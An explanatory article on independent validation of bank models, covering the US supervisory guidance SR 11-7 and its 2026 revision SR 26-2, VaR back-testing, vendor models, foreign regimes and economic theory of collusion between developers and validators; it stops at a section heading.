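# Independent model validation and vendor models in banks

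## How banks use models and how validators check them

Model validation means checking whether a quantitative model performs as expected and where it stops being reliable. Banks validate models because they use them in most of their financial decisions, including whom to lend to and at what price, what a bond is worth, and how much capital to hold against market losses. Someone who built a model, or whose bonus depends on its answers, is a poor judge of it. Since 2011, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have therefore asked banks to use competent, independent validators. Independent means that the validators have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in its approval. Bankers know the supervisors' 2011 document as SR 11-7; a shorter text, SR 26-2, replaced it in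 April 2026.

### What counts as a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. A model had an input part that delivered data and assumptions, a processing part that turned them into estimates, and a reporting part that put the estimates into a form a business could act on. A method based on expert judgment also counted if its output was a number. The current definition, from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers only complex methods. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

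The standard example in lending is a probability of default (PD) model, which estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a set period, usually a year. The inputs are facts about the applicant, such as income, debts and repayment history. The processing part is a formula a statistician fitted to past loans, and the report is the percentage a loan officer sees beside the application.

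A trading desk relies on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. The inputs are the desk's positions at the close of business and a history of price movements. The processing part estimates the range of possible gains and losses for the next day. The report might be a single line giving a one-day 99 percent VaR of $10 million, which means the desk should expect to lose more than $10 million on about one day in a hundred.

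To detect fraud, a bank gives a model the amount, place and time of a card payment, along with the customer's habits. The model computes a score, and investigators receive the results as a queue of alerts.

The division into parts matters to a validator because an error in any part can spoil the result. For example, a correct formula gives a wrong PD if the incomes fed into it are two years old, and a report misleads the loan officer if it presents a correct PD as a five-year figure.

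### A wrong model, or a sound one in the wrong place

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model output that is wrong or misused. The model may contain an error in its theory, sample, code or data, or the bank may use a sound model for a purpose it was not built for. A PD model that works well for salaried borrowers, for example, can fail badly on the self-employed, whose incomes move differently. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that banks misapply models on purpose when they extend an existing model to a new product, and by accident when customers or markets change but the model does not. Accidental misuse seems harder to catch, since nobody has changed the model and so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

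Models also use each other's outputs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for its examiners, pointed out that a VaR model needs the current value of everything on the trading book, and that for many instruments this value comes from a separate pricing model. An error in the pricing model then makes the VaR figure wrong, and a validator who checks only the VaR formula will not find it.

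### One loan-default model, from design to retirement

Suppose a mid-sized bank wants a PD model for unsecured personal loans to salaried customers. (The bank and its figures are invented for illustration.) The developer, usually a statistician, begins with a written statement of purpose, then collects records of past loans and marks those that defaulted within twelve months. A common choice of formula is logistic regression:

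PD = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the borrower, and the fitting procedure finds the values of a and the b's that make the recorded pattern of defaults most likely. The formula always gives a value between 0 and 1. If the sum in the inner brackets is −3.9 for an applicant, the PD is about 2.0 percent, and if heavier debts raise the sum to −3.2, the PD rises to about 3.9 percent. The developer tests the formula on loans that were not used in the fitting, tries extreme inputs, and documents each choice in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with the model could understand how it works and what its limits are.

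The model's owner is normally a manager in the business that needs it, in this case the head of personal lending. The owner is responsible for the model's use and performance, makes sure it is validated, and gives the validators what they need. The validator usually works in a separate risk department. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected validators to provide "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed.

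If the validator finds nothing serious, the bank approves the model. If there were significant deficiencies, the 2011 guidance called for the bank to withhold the model, or allow it only under tight constraints, until the developer fixed them. If they couldn't be fixed within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model. Under the Federal Reserve's current text, validation still generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model earlier if the people relying on it know its limits and the bank applies suitable controls.

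Loan officers who use the model notice things that developers miss, and their complaints help the bank correct it. But users are less likely to question an answer that works to their advantage, as the Federal Reserve and OCC noted. A lending team with a volume target will probably protest when PDs look too high and say little when they look too low, so monitoring cannot rest on user feedback alone. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank reviewed each model at least once a year, validated any material change, and kept an inventory of models in development, in use and recently retired.

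Two further parties watch the validators. Internal audit does not repeat the validation. Its staff check whether validations happened on time, whether the inventory is complete, and whether the validators have the skill, the standing and the incentives to report bad news. The outside supervisor sends examiners, who under the OCC's handbook looked at the clarity of the documentation, the problems the validators had found, and what management had done about them. (The OCC (2026) rescinded that handbook along with the 2011 guidance.)

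The OCC described this arrangement as three lines of defense: the business units, independent risk management, and internal audit. It also noted that a bank's leading developers and validators tend to have very similar technical skills, so they start consulting each other informally, which can unintentionally weaken their separation. In a small bank, both groups may report to the same person. One remedy the OCC suggested was a management committee that votes on disputes between the two groups, with that person typically abstaining.

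### The three elements of validation

The 2011 guidance divided validation into three elements, and SR 26-2 keeps them: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To assess the conceptual soundness of the personal-loan model, the validator asks whether the design suits its purpose. Much of this work is reading, to find out why the model uses these variables and not others, and whether the loans in the sample resemble those the bank now wants to make. One common problem is that the bank has repayment records only for applicants it accepted, so the model is built without direct evidence about the kind of person the bank used to turn away. Another is a sample drawn entirely from good years. The validator also runs sensitivity tests, changing an input slightly to see whether the PD moves by a reasonable amount, then changing several inputs together to look for unexpected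 interactions. An increase in the PD from 2 to 4 percent after a small rise in debt might be defensible, but an increase to 20 percent would probably mean the model is unstable.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes live. The bank checks that the data arriving each day are accurate and complete, and that nobody has changed the code without approval. It also tracks overrides, the cases where a loan officer sets aside the model's answer. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently turn out better than the model, suggest that the model needs rebuilding.

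Monitoring also includes benchmarking, or comparing a model's inputs and outputs with those of another model or data source. For a PD model, the benchmark might be a credit bureau's data or an outside firm's model. The bank should investigate any gap between the two, but the gap does not show which is wrong, because the benchmark is also an estimate. Agreement is evidence in the model's favor, but two models built on similar data can make the same mistake, and the Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks against taking too much comfort from agreement.

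Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. In back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, the validator compares forecasts with actual results from a period that the developer did not use to build the model. Suppose a model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2 percent probability of default (PD) within a year, and so predicts 100 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation of that count would be √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, and the total would fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20. A count of 140 would then be very hard to attribute to chance.

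But borrowers do not default independently. A recession causes many of them to default at once, so the true range is wider than the calculated one, and the validator has to judge whether the model left out something important or the year was simply bad.

What the bank uses the model for also matters. If every PD is half what it should be, the model can still rank borrowers perfectly from safest to riskiest, so the bank can use it to choose among applicants but not to set interest rates. The OCC's handbook distinguished discriminatory power, which is how well a model ranks borrowers, from predictive power, which is how accurate its PDs are.

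A bank must wait a year to back-test a PD model's one-year forecasts, and by then it has made another year's loans based on them. In the meantime, validators use early-warning measures such as missed payments in the first few months. The 2011 guidance treated both these measures and tests on held-out data as complements to back-testing, not substitutes. When held-out data come from the same years as the rest of the sample, as they often do, they cannot show how the model would perform in a different economy.

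### A back-test of value-at-risk

VaR is easier to back-test because every trading day gives a new result. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, set out the method in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The bank compares each day's profit or loss with the model's VaR figure for that day. If the loss is larger than the VaR figure, the day counts as an exception. At the 99 percent confidence level, an accurate model should produce an average of 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

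The actual count will vary by chance. If the days are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each count. The figures below come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, except for the expected counts, which are calculated by multiplication.

| Share of days the model really covers | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of exactly 3 | Chance of exactly 12 |
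|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| 98% | 5 | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 96% | 10 | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.1% | 11.6% |

A validator who counts three exceptions in a year does not have grounds to reject the model, because an accurate model produces three or more in 45.7 percent of years. The count does not show that the model is accurate either, since an accurate model is only about 1.5 times as likely to produce exactly three exceptions as a model that covers only 98 percent of days.

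An accurate model has almost no chance of producing twelve exceptions, which is about the number expected from a model that covers 95 percent of days. The validator should conclude that there is almost certainly a problem with either the model or the way the bank ran the test.

To find out which, the validator examines each of the twelve days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts a day with a missing profit or VaR figure as an exception, so some of the twelve may be record-keeping failures. Others may come from trades the desk made during the day, which a model based on the previous evening's positions does not include. Banks therefore run the test twice, once with actual profit and loss and once with the profit or loss that would have resulted had the positions stayed unchanged. The higher count is the official one. Trading during the day is the more likely cause if the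 twelve exceptions appear only in the actual figures, but the VaR calculation is suspect if they appear in both. Exceptions clustered within a few weeks suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile. They also undermine the assumption that days are independent, which the odds depend on.

Supervisors place a whole bank in a green zone for zero to four exceptions, an amber zone for five to nine, and a red zone for ten or more. The multiplier in the bank's capital requirement rises in steps from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model's use. Twelve exceptions therefore put a bank in the red zone, but a single trading desk loses the right to use its own model for capital purposes only above twelve at this level of confidence.

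The test is weak at detecting moderate errors. A model that covers 98 percent of days produces twice as many exceptions as it should, but stays in the green zone 43.9 percent of the time. At 97 percent coverage, the figure is 12.8 percent. The Basel Committee describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which is fair for models that cover 95 or 96 percent of days but seems too optimistic for those that cover 98 percent. The Committee calculated in 1996 that, if trading results follow a normal distribution, a true 99 percent VaR is nearly a quarter larger than a 97 percent one, so the shortfall can be substantial. It chose zones because, as it acknowledges, no single cut-off would reject the bad models and spare the good ones.

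### Why banks buy models, and which ones

Banks buy or license many of their models from outside firms, which may withhold the code, data or method. These are called vendor models. A small bank may buy models because it employs no quantitative developers. The Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that such a bank could rely on vendors, provided it chose models and variables that suited its size and business. A bank may also have too little data of its own. A lender with 3,000 loans and a default rate of 2 percent sees about 60 defaults a year, which is few for estimating a formula with a dozen variables, while a credit bureau can pool the records of many lenders. Cost and convenience are other reasons to buy.

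Credit scores are the clearest example of vendor models in banks. The OCC noted that banks often buy them and that the buyer's staff have no part in choosing the variables. A bank may then use the score as an input to its own probability of default (PD) model, so a model it regards as built in-house contains a vendor's model.

Outside firms also sell prepayment models, which estimate how quickly borrowers will pay off their loans ahead of schedule. Mortgage borrowers tend to repay early when interest rates fall and they can refinance, which costs the lender interest it had counted on. The OCC listed prepayment speeds among the things that are hard to model, because they depend on human behavior.

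Loss-allowance models estimate how much a bank should set aside for loans it does not expect to collect in full. An error in these models can hide existing bad loans and delay the bank in acknowledging them, but it does not create new ones.

Transaction-monitoring models search payments for signs of money laundering. They are difficult to validate, whether the bank or a vendor built them, because nobody knows how much laundering passed through the bank in a given year. Many of these models therefore have no true total to back-test against. Validators instead examine the alerts the model raised, for instance by measuring the share that led to a report to the authorities. They also search a sample of the activity that raised no alert for cases the model missed. This second check is more informative, because a model that flags only the most blatant cases will do very well on the first.

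A bank remains responsible for a model it buys from a vendor. The Federal Reserve holds that the principles of model risk management still apply when the vendor does not disclose the code, data or method, although the validator then has less to examine.

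## What supervisors have asked of validators since 2011

US supervisors have wanted someone other than a model's builder to criticize it and be able to get it changed, whether the bank built the model or bought it. The OCC's 2000 bulletin dealt mainly with validation. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC issued SR 11-7, which also covered who the validators are, whom they report to, how the bank pays them, and what happens when they object. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the text in 2017. In April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 21-page document with a 12-page one.

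### Effective challenge and its three conditions

Effective challenge was the guiding principle of the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC. Validators had to find a model's limits and also "produce appropriate changes", so an accurate report that nobody acted on did not meet the standard. The agencies held that effective challenge depended on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

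The agencies thought people challenge a model more readily when they are more separate from its development and when the bank's pay practices and culture support them. A bank could tie validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they had been. This implies, though the agencies did not say so, that a bank should not reward validators for the number of models they approve or give them a share of the lending unit's profits. The agencies described a supportive culture as one in which people question decisions, but said little about how a bank might create it.

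Validators needed both the technical skill to analyze a model and a good knowledge of the business that used it, since a flaw in a PD model may be obvious only to someone who knows how the bank finds its borrowers. They could learn a great deal from the developer but could not rely on the developer as an objective or sole source of information. A bank short of skilled people could hire outside validators, as long as it named someone on its own staff who could understand and evaluate their work.

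Validators' influence came from explicit authority, stature within the bank, and the support of senior managers. They needed the authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings higher up, and they needed to report to someone senior enough to get the problems fixed. Risk-control staff were to have the power to restrict a model's use. Any exceptions they granted to the usual validation procedures had to be temporary and subject to controls such as deadlines and limits on use.

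The agencies also suggested judging whether validators had influence by looking for a pattern of cases in which the bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. This is better evidence than a job title, but a bank with excellent developers would have few such cases, and validators who know that someone is counting can ask for small changes to raise the count.

Weak incentives, competence or influence can each let a bad model through, but they leave different records. Suppose a developer fits a personal-loan PD model only to loans from good years. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date may notice this and keep quiet, and one who knows little about lending may not notice at all. Both leave a clean validation report, so internal audit will struggle to detect either weakness by reading it. A validator with little influence may report the flaw, but the head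 of personal lending may launch the model anyway. That leaves a report with a finding in it and a model that nobody changed, which an auditor can spot fairly easily.

### Independence as a means

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that validation involves "a degree of independence from model development and use". Independence was "not an end in itself" but a way to align validators' incentives with the goals of validation. Separate reporting lines might support independence, but the agencies did not demand a separate validation department. They wanted independence judged by actions and outcomes, because a bank might have other ways to ensure objectivity and prevent bias.

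The agencies wanted critical review that led to better models. Such review requires incentives, which are stronger when validators are separate from model developers, so separation served the goal only indirectly. On this reasoning, a bank with timid validators had a problem even if its organization chart fully separated them from developers, while a bank with less separation might not have one if its validators regularly got models changed.

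The agencies accepted that developers and users could do some validation work most effectively themselves, provided that an independent party critically reviewed the work and carried out additional activities of its own. Letting developers do some of the work is sensible, since they already have the data and the code. If the developer of a PD model back-tests it on two later years of loans, for instance, the validator might ask why the developer chose those years, rerun part of the calculation, and add a test the developer did not run, such as a separate result for self-employed borrowers. The additional test is probably the most valuable part, because an interested party can do every calculation correctly and still choose the calculations that make the model look good.

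Similarly, internal auditors who performed validation work were not to take part in assessing the bank's overall framework for model risk, since they would have been assessing their own work.

Judging independence by outcomes is harder than judging it from an organization chart, which an examiner can read in an hour. To decide whether the validators of a PD model missed something important, the examiner needs roughly the skills of a validator, and the defaults that would show whether they did may be years away.

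The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the 2011 guidance with its revision. It describes substantial spending under the 2011 guidance on periodic validation cycles, documentation standards and organizational structures. Examiners can check all of these without understanding the models, which may help explain why banks spent money on them.

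### How a yearly review became a yearly validation

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank had to review each year whether a model was working as intended and whether the existing validation work was sufficient. The answer could simply be yes. Separately, the Federal Reserve and OCC called it "generally good practice" to repeat the full validation process at some fixed interval, but did not specify the interval.

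Many readers took the interval to be a year. As a result, the OCC said in an October 2025 bulletin to community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets), even small banks with simple operations had carried out full validations every year or set up in-house modeling teams in case something happened to a vendor model, whether or not their risks justified it.

The OCC clarified in a bulletin that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models annually. It promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely because of the frequency or scope of its validation, as long as these were reasonable given the bank's risks, activities and use of models. It also described the bulletin as a first step in a broader review covering banks of all sizes.

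The OCC presented all this as a misunderstanding of guidance it had intended as a set of principles. The 2011 text largely supports that account. It told banks to adapt its principles to their circumstances, and it said that a community bank with a few moderately complex models might need to do much less than a large bank. But it also told all banks to confirm that their practices conformed to its principles, and it used the word "should" in almost every paragraph. A cautious compliance officer at a small bank could reasonably have decided that a full validation every year was the safe choice. The OCC did not say who had misunderstood the guidance, but its plan to repeat the message to its examiners suggests that some of them had read it the same way.

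### What the agencies changed in April 2026

Six months later the agencies replaced the guidance for everyone. The table compares the two texts on the points that concern validators.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence | Independence takes the place of incentives |
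| Independence | A degree of it, with no stake in the approval; actions and outcomes are the measure | Enough to maintain objectivity | No advice on validators' pay or performance reviews |
| Quality of validation | Depends on how critically people review the model | Depends on rigor and effectiveness, not organizational structure | Mostly a change of emphasis |
| Validation work by developers | Acceptable if an independent party reviews it and adds to it | No specific provision | The explicit safeguard is gone |
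| Frequency | Review of each model at least once a year | Varies with the model, its changes and its data | The yearly minimum is gone |
| Size of bank | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | The threshold |
| Effect of non-compliance | No statement | No supervisory criticism | The statement, though the policy is older |

The Federal Reserve has kept the concept of effective challenge with nearly the same meaning. It now describes effective challenge as work done from a model's development through its monitoring, by experts with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and the standing to effect change.

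Orrick's lawyers conclude that the agencies have de-emphasized the independence of validation, which they call a notable shift. They point to the new statement that the quality of validation depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on the organizational structure of the bank's risk management function. That statement departs less from the 2011 guidance than it seems to, because the agencies had already said then that independence was not an end in itself and had put outcomes ahead of reporting lines. In one respect they now give independence more weight, since they include it in the definition of effective challenge, whereas before they treated it as a means of strengthening incentives.

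The larger change is that SR 26-2 leaves out advice on validators' pay and performance reviews, explicit authority for them to take findings higher up, and a general statement that they should have no stake in the result. It does mention conflicts of interest, with misaligned incentives between developers and validators as an example, but it does not explain how much independence is sufficient or how a bank would know. These omissions do not hurt a bank that already has strong validators, but they make it easier for a bank to justify spending less on validators.

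The agencies have also dropped the provision on developers' validation work, including its instruction that the independent party should do additional work of its own. They now say only that developers may test a model in collaboration with its users, and that sound practice includes critical analysis of the developmental evidence. Most banks will presumably still have someone independent look at developers' tests, because effective challenge makes little sense otherwise.

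The agencies now let the timing of validation depend on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and the limits of the data. They also let a bank classify a model as immaterial, after which the bank may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it important. This is a reasonable way to save effort. But without a compulsory yearly review as a fixed occasion to check, a bank may not notice that a model is gradually becoming important, as when it uses a small pilot model for more and more of its lending.

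The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has significant exposure to model risk, because its models are numerous and complex or because its activities go beyond traditional community banking. Orrick contrasts the new threshold with an earlier one of $1 billion. That figure is not in the 2011 text and probably comes from the FDIC's adoption of the guidance in 2017.

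### What "no supervisory criticism" leaves in place

SR 26-2 states that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote to that sentence says the Federal Reserve and the other agencies may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". Without the footnote, the sentence would make effective challenge optional. The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. This wording fits the footnote better because it leaves examiners free to treat poor validation as part of a larger problem.

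The policy was already in the 2021 regulations that the footnote cites, under which examiners do not criticize a bank for failing to comply with guidance as such. SR 11-7 was therefore formally unenforceable for its last five years. The OCC's account of yearly validations shows that banks still treated it as binding, so a document's formal status seems to matter less than what banks expect examiners to do. The new text places the disclaimer prominently on its second page.

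How much the footnote preserves depends on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound", which the OCC and the FDIC have since narrowed in a joint rule adopted in August 2026 and effective from 2 November. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), an unsafe or unsound practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already done damage or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's financial condition or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule also sets standards for "matters requiring attention", the notices in which examiners tell a bank to correct something. The OCC (2026) expects the definition to lead examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the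 rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

This matters for validation because validation is mostly process and documentation. If an examiner finds that the validators of a large bank's PD model report to the head of lending and have never asked for a change, the new definition would require the examiner to argue that this is likely to cause material harm. The natural way to do that is to show that the PDs are badly wrong. A good validator would have established whether they are, but this bank does not know. The examiner can act most easily after losses have appeared, when validation is no longer much use.

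Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, had asked regulators to scrap the recent policies that set this higher bar for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism. Her concern was cyber risk rather than model guidance, but those policies also determine how much practical effect the footnote has.

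### The argument over the change

The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry, and advances in modeling as reasons for the revision. They argued mainly that one standard cannot suit every bank. The OCC observed that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another that has different risks or uses a similar model for a different purpose. This argument reflects a complaint about validating by checklist. When a bank validates a simple model every year because it believes it must, its validators have less time for the models that could do serious damage.

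Bankers agreed and also objected to how supervisors had assessed AI. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) quotes Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, as saying that supervisors had often evaluated banks' use of AI under guidance written before the technology existed. In his view, this created a great deal of uncertainty and made it harder for banks to innovate. He welcomed the agencies' decision to exclude generative and agentic AI from the new guidance.

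The case for less detailed guidance is strongest for small banks. A lender with a handful of standard models has little to gain from an in-house modeling team, and the OCC had evidence that some such lenders were building one. But the OCC had already addressed that problem in October 2025 by telling community banks that they did not have to validate annually. The burden on small banks therefore cannot explain why the agencies also removed the detail on pay, authority and developers' work for banks above $30 billion. For those banks, the agencies would have to argue that the detail encouraged box-ticking or was no longer needed. They may be right, but neither the guidance nor the OCC's bulletins quantify the burden or cite a study of whether the detailed expectations had improved models.

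Critics start from the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, recalls that banks had relied on models that underestimated how badly things could go wrong at once, without enough independent challenge. The author accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models was slowing careful work and thinks the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit, but objects that the agencies did not replace it. Examiners will still ask a bank to describe its effective challenge, and the bank will have less guidance on how to answer.

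Most of that commentary concerns AI, but one of its arguments applies directly to validators. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but the author argues that neither was designed to challenge rather than confirm. These examples show the danger of weak oversight, and they are also good evidence for the agencies' claim that an organizational structure does not guarantee a rigorous review.

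Another objection is that validators may lose influence. A validator who tells a profitable business to stop using a model is usually the weaker party in the argument. Under SR 11-7, the validator could add that supervisors expected the bank to fix the problem, and managers had reason to believe it. If a bank now thinks that examiners will not criticize it for weak validation, its validators lose some of that authority, even if the organization chart stays the same. This seems plausible, though it is too early for evidence. The effect is probably smallest for models that determine regulatory capital, because the capital rules for the largest banks already had their own explicit validation requirements when the agencies wrote the 2011 guidance.

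The disagreement is largely about whether examiners can judge the rigor of a validation directly. If they can, they lose little by giving less attention to reporting lines. If they can't, they lose more, because reporting lines, pay and a yearly schedule were imperfect signs of rigor that they could at least check, and SR 26-2 offers few others.

In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future", covering model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular. The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The FDIC has since published a separate request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on examinations of banks' information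 technology. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reported that the OCC issued a framework in early November for examiners who look at generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have published their joint request on models by then.

### Britain, Canada and the euro area

Supervisors elsewhere have kept more of the structure. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. Independent validation is one of its five principles. The Authority expects validators to be independent of a model's developers and owners and to have enough standing to challenge them, which is close to what American supervisors asked for in 2011.

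Britain's SS1/23 adds a requirement that a bank identify a senior manager who takes overall responsibility for managing model risk. Under Britain's regime for senior bankers, that manager answers to the regulator, and so has a personal reason to listen when a validator objects. But SS1/23 covers only banks and similar firms with permission to use their own models for calculating capital, so its scope is narrower than SR 11-7's was.

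Canada's new guidance, unlike the American guidance, has no size threshold. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, issued a new version of its *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The Office expects every institution it supervises to manage model risk, in proportion to its size and the risk of each model, and to have people who are independent of development review its models. A small Canadian bank may end up doing no more work than an American bank of the same size, but the guideline still applies to it.

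The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, is the most specific about organization. Its *ECB guide to internal models* (2025) covers only the models banks use to calculate capital requirements. For credit risk models, the ECB accepts three arrangements. Developers and validators can work in separate units that report to different senior managers, in separate units that report to the same senior manager, or in a single unit, provided that different people develop and validate each model. The ECB accepts the single unit only at banks that are not systemically important, and it relies on internal audit to check that the validators there are independent in practice.

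The ECB can also do more than criticize, because a bank needs its permission to use such a model for capital purposes. A large euro-area bank with a single unit could not defend that arrangement by pointing to the models its validators had improved, though an American bank could make that argument even under SR 11-7. Requiring separate units gives the ECB a minimum that it can verify from outside, but a bank with poor validators can meet it too, so the ECB still has to examine the quality of the validation work.

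## Theory and experiment: when a separate checker catches more errors

The argument for separating validators from developers assumes that developers gain when the bank approves their model, that a checker who does not share that gain reports more faults, and that the bank fixes the faults a checker reports. Economists have modeled each step, mostly to study auditors and supervisors. The argument also assumes that the checker can see faults the developer overlooked. The best evidence on that comes from software engineering, where researchers had 27 people write the same program and counted how often the programs failed on the same input.

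The steps multiply:

share of faults fixed = share found × share of those reported × share of those fixed

If a validator finds 80 percent of the serious faults and reports 90 percent of those, and the bank fixes 75 percent of the reported faults, then the bank fixes 54 percent of all serious faults. (Figures in this section without a named source are hypothetical.) Removing the validator's stake in approval should raise the share reported, but it doesn't directly affect the share found or the share fixed.

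The word "independence" can mislead because bank supervisors and statisticians use it differently. Supervisors mean that the validator has no stake in the model, which a bank can arrange through reporting lines and pay. Statisticians call two parties' errors independent when one party missing a fault doesn't change the probability that the other will miss it. A validator with no stake in a model can still miss the same faults as its developer.

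### What builders stand to gain

Developers usually get credit for finishing a model, and the business that ordered it wants to start using it. But developers also suffer if their model fails visibly, so they are most tempted to play down a fault when failure would come late or be hard to trace. A probability-of-default (PD) model can be badly wrong for years while its developer collects bonuses and changes jobs. A separate checker should therefore matter more for a PD model than for a value-at-risk (VaR) model, whose forecasts can be checked against daily results.

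Builders do not seem to overrate their work by nature. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked student programmers to estimate how reliable their own programs were. Of the 21 who answered, 15 estimated 98 percent or lower, but even the worst program later gave correct results on 99 percent of tests. Some students may have been estimating the chance that their program had no faults at all, which would make their estimates less modest. Still, no bonus depended on their answers, and their caution fits the view that builders become poor judges mainly because of what they stand to gain.

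### What it takes to keep a checker honest

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies an organization with a principal at the top, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. In a bank, these could be the board, the developer and the validator. The agent knows something the principal does not, and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence of it. If reporting that evidence would cost the agent money, the agent can offer the supervisor part of the money to keep quiet. The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for a report as the agent would pay for silence, but this is expensive. Tirole concluded that such coalitions between agent and supervisor may considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy.

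If a developer will lose a $40,000 bonus when the validator reports a flaw, the developer would give up anything less than that to prevent the report. A validator on a fixed salary gains nothing by reporting, so a much smaller favor might be enough to keep the validator quiet. Cash bribes for validation reports are presumably rare, but the favor could be a good word with the head of lending, help with next year's models, or a job on the developer's team. The premise that a disinterested checker reports more is therefore weaker than it looks, because the developer can give a validator on a fixed salary a stake in the result.

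Tirole's key assumption is that the supervisor's evidence is hard, meaning that the supervisor can hide it but not invent it. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft. Validators use both kinds of evidence. Twelve exceptions in a VaR back-test are hard evidence, while the opinion that a PD model's sample comes from unusually good years is partly soft. Paying validators for findings should work fairly well for back-tests, but on matters of judgment it would also reward them for raising objections they do not believe.

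*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) points out that the supervisor in Tirole's model also dislikes risk. The best contract is therefore a compromise between preventing collusion and giving the supervisor a steady income. Whether a validator finds a serious flaw in a given year depends partly on which models come up for review. If much of the pay depends on findings, a good validator can earn less in some years by chance, and the bank will have to offer more on average to keep them.

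*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model of collusion, in which the supervisor hides a finding, to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. It shows that the principal can ignore this second type if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That condition probably holds for a simple back-test but not for a complex model that takes months to examine. The second type is also harder for internal audit to detect, because a validator who never ran a test has no result to conceal.

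Heavier penalties for developers are one remedy, but they can make collusion harder to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor's reports to write a contract with a better-informed manager. Because the auditor's methods are imperfect, the auditor and the manager can collude. A heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The shareholders therefore do best with less than the maximum deterrent, and production stays below its ideal level even if auditing costs nothing and punishments have no limit.

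Kofman and Lawarree also found that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. A bank that never holds developers responsible for bad models therefore gets little from its validators, but dismissing a developer after every failed validation gives developers a strong reason to win the validator over. The sensible penalty is somewhere in between, though a bank can't determine it from the model's general results.

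The same paper distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are costly but never collude. A bank's own validators resemble the internal kind, except that they are not free. Consultants resemble the external kind, but Kofman and Lawarree assumed that external auditors are honest. A consulting firm that hopes to validate next year's models has a reason to please the people who will choose the validator.

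### Why opposed tasks may need different people

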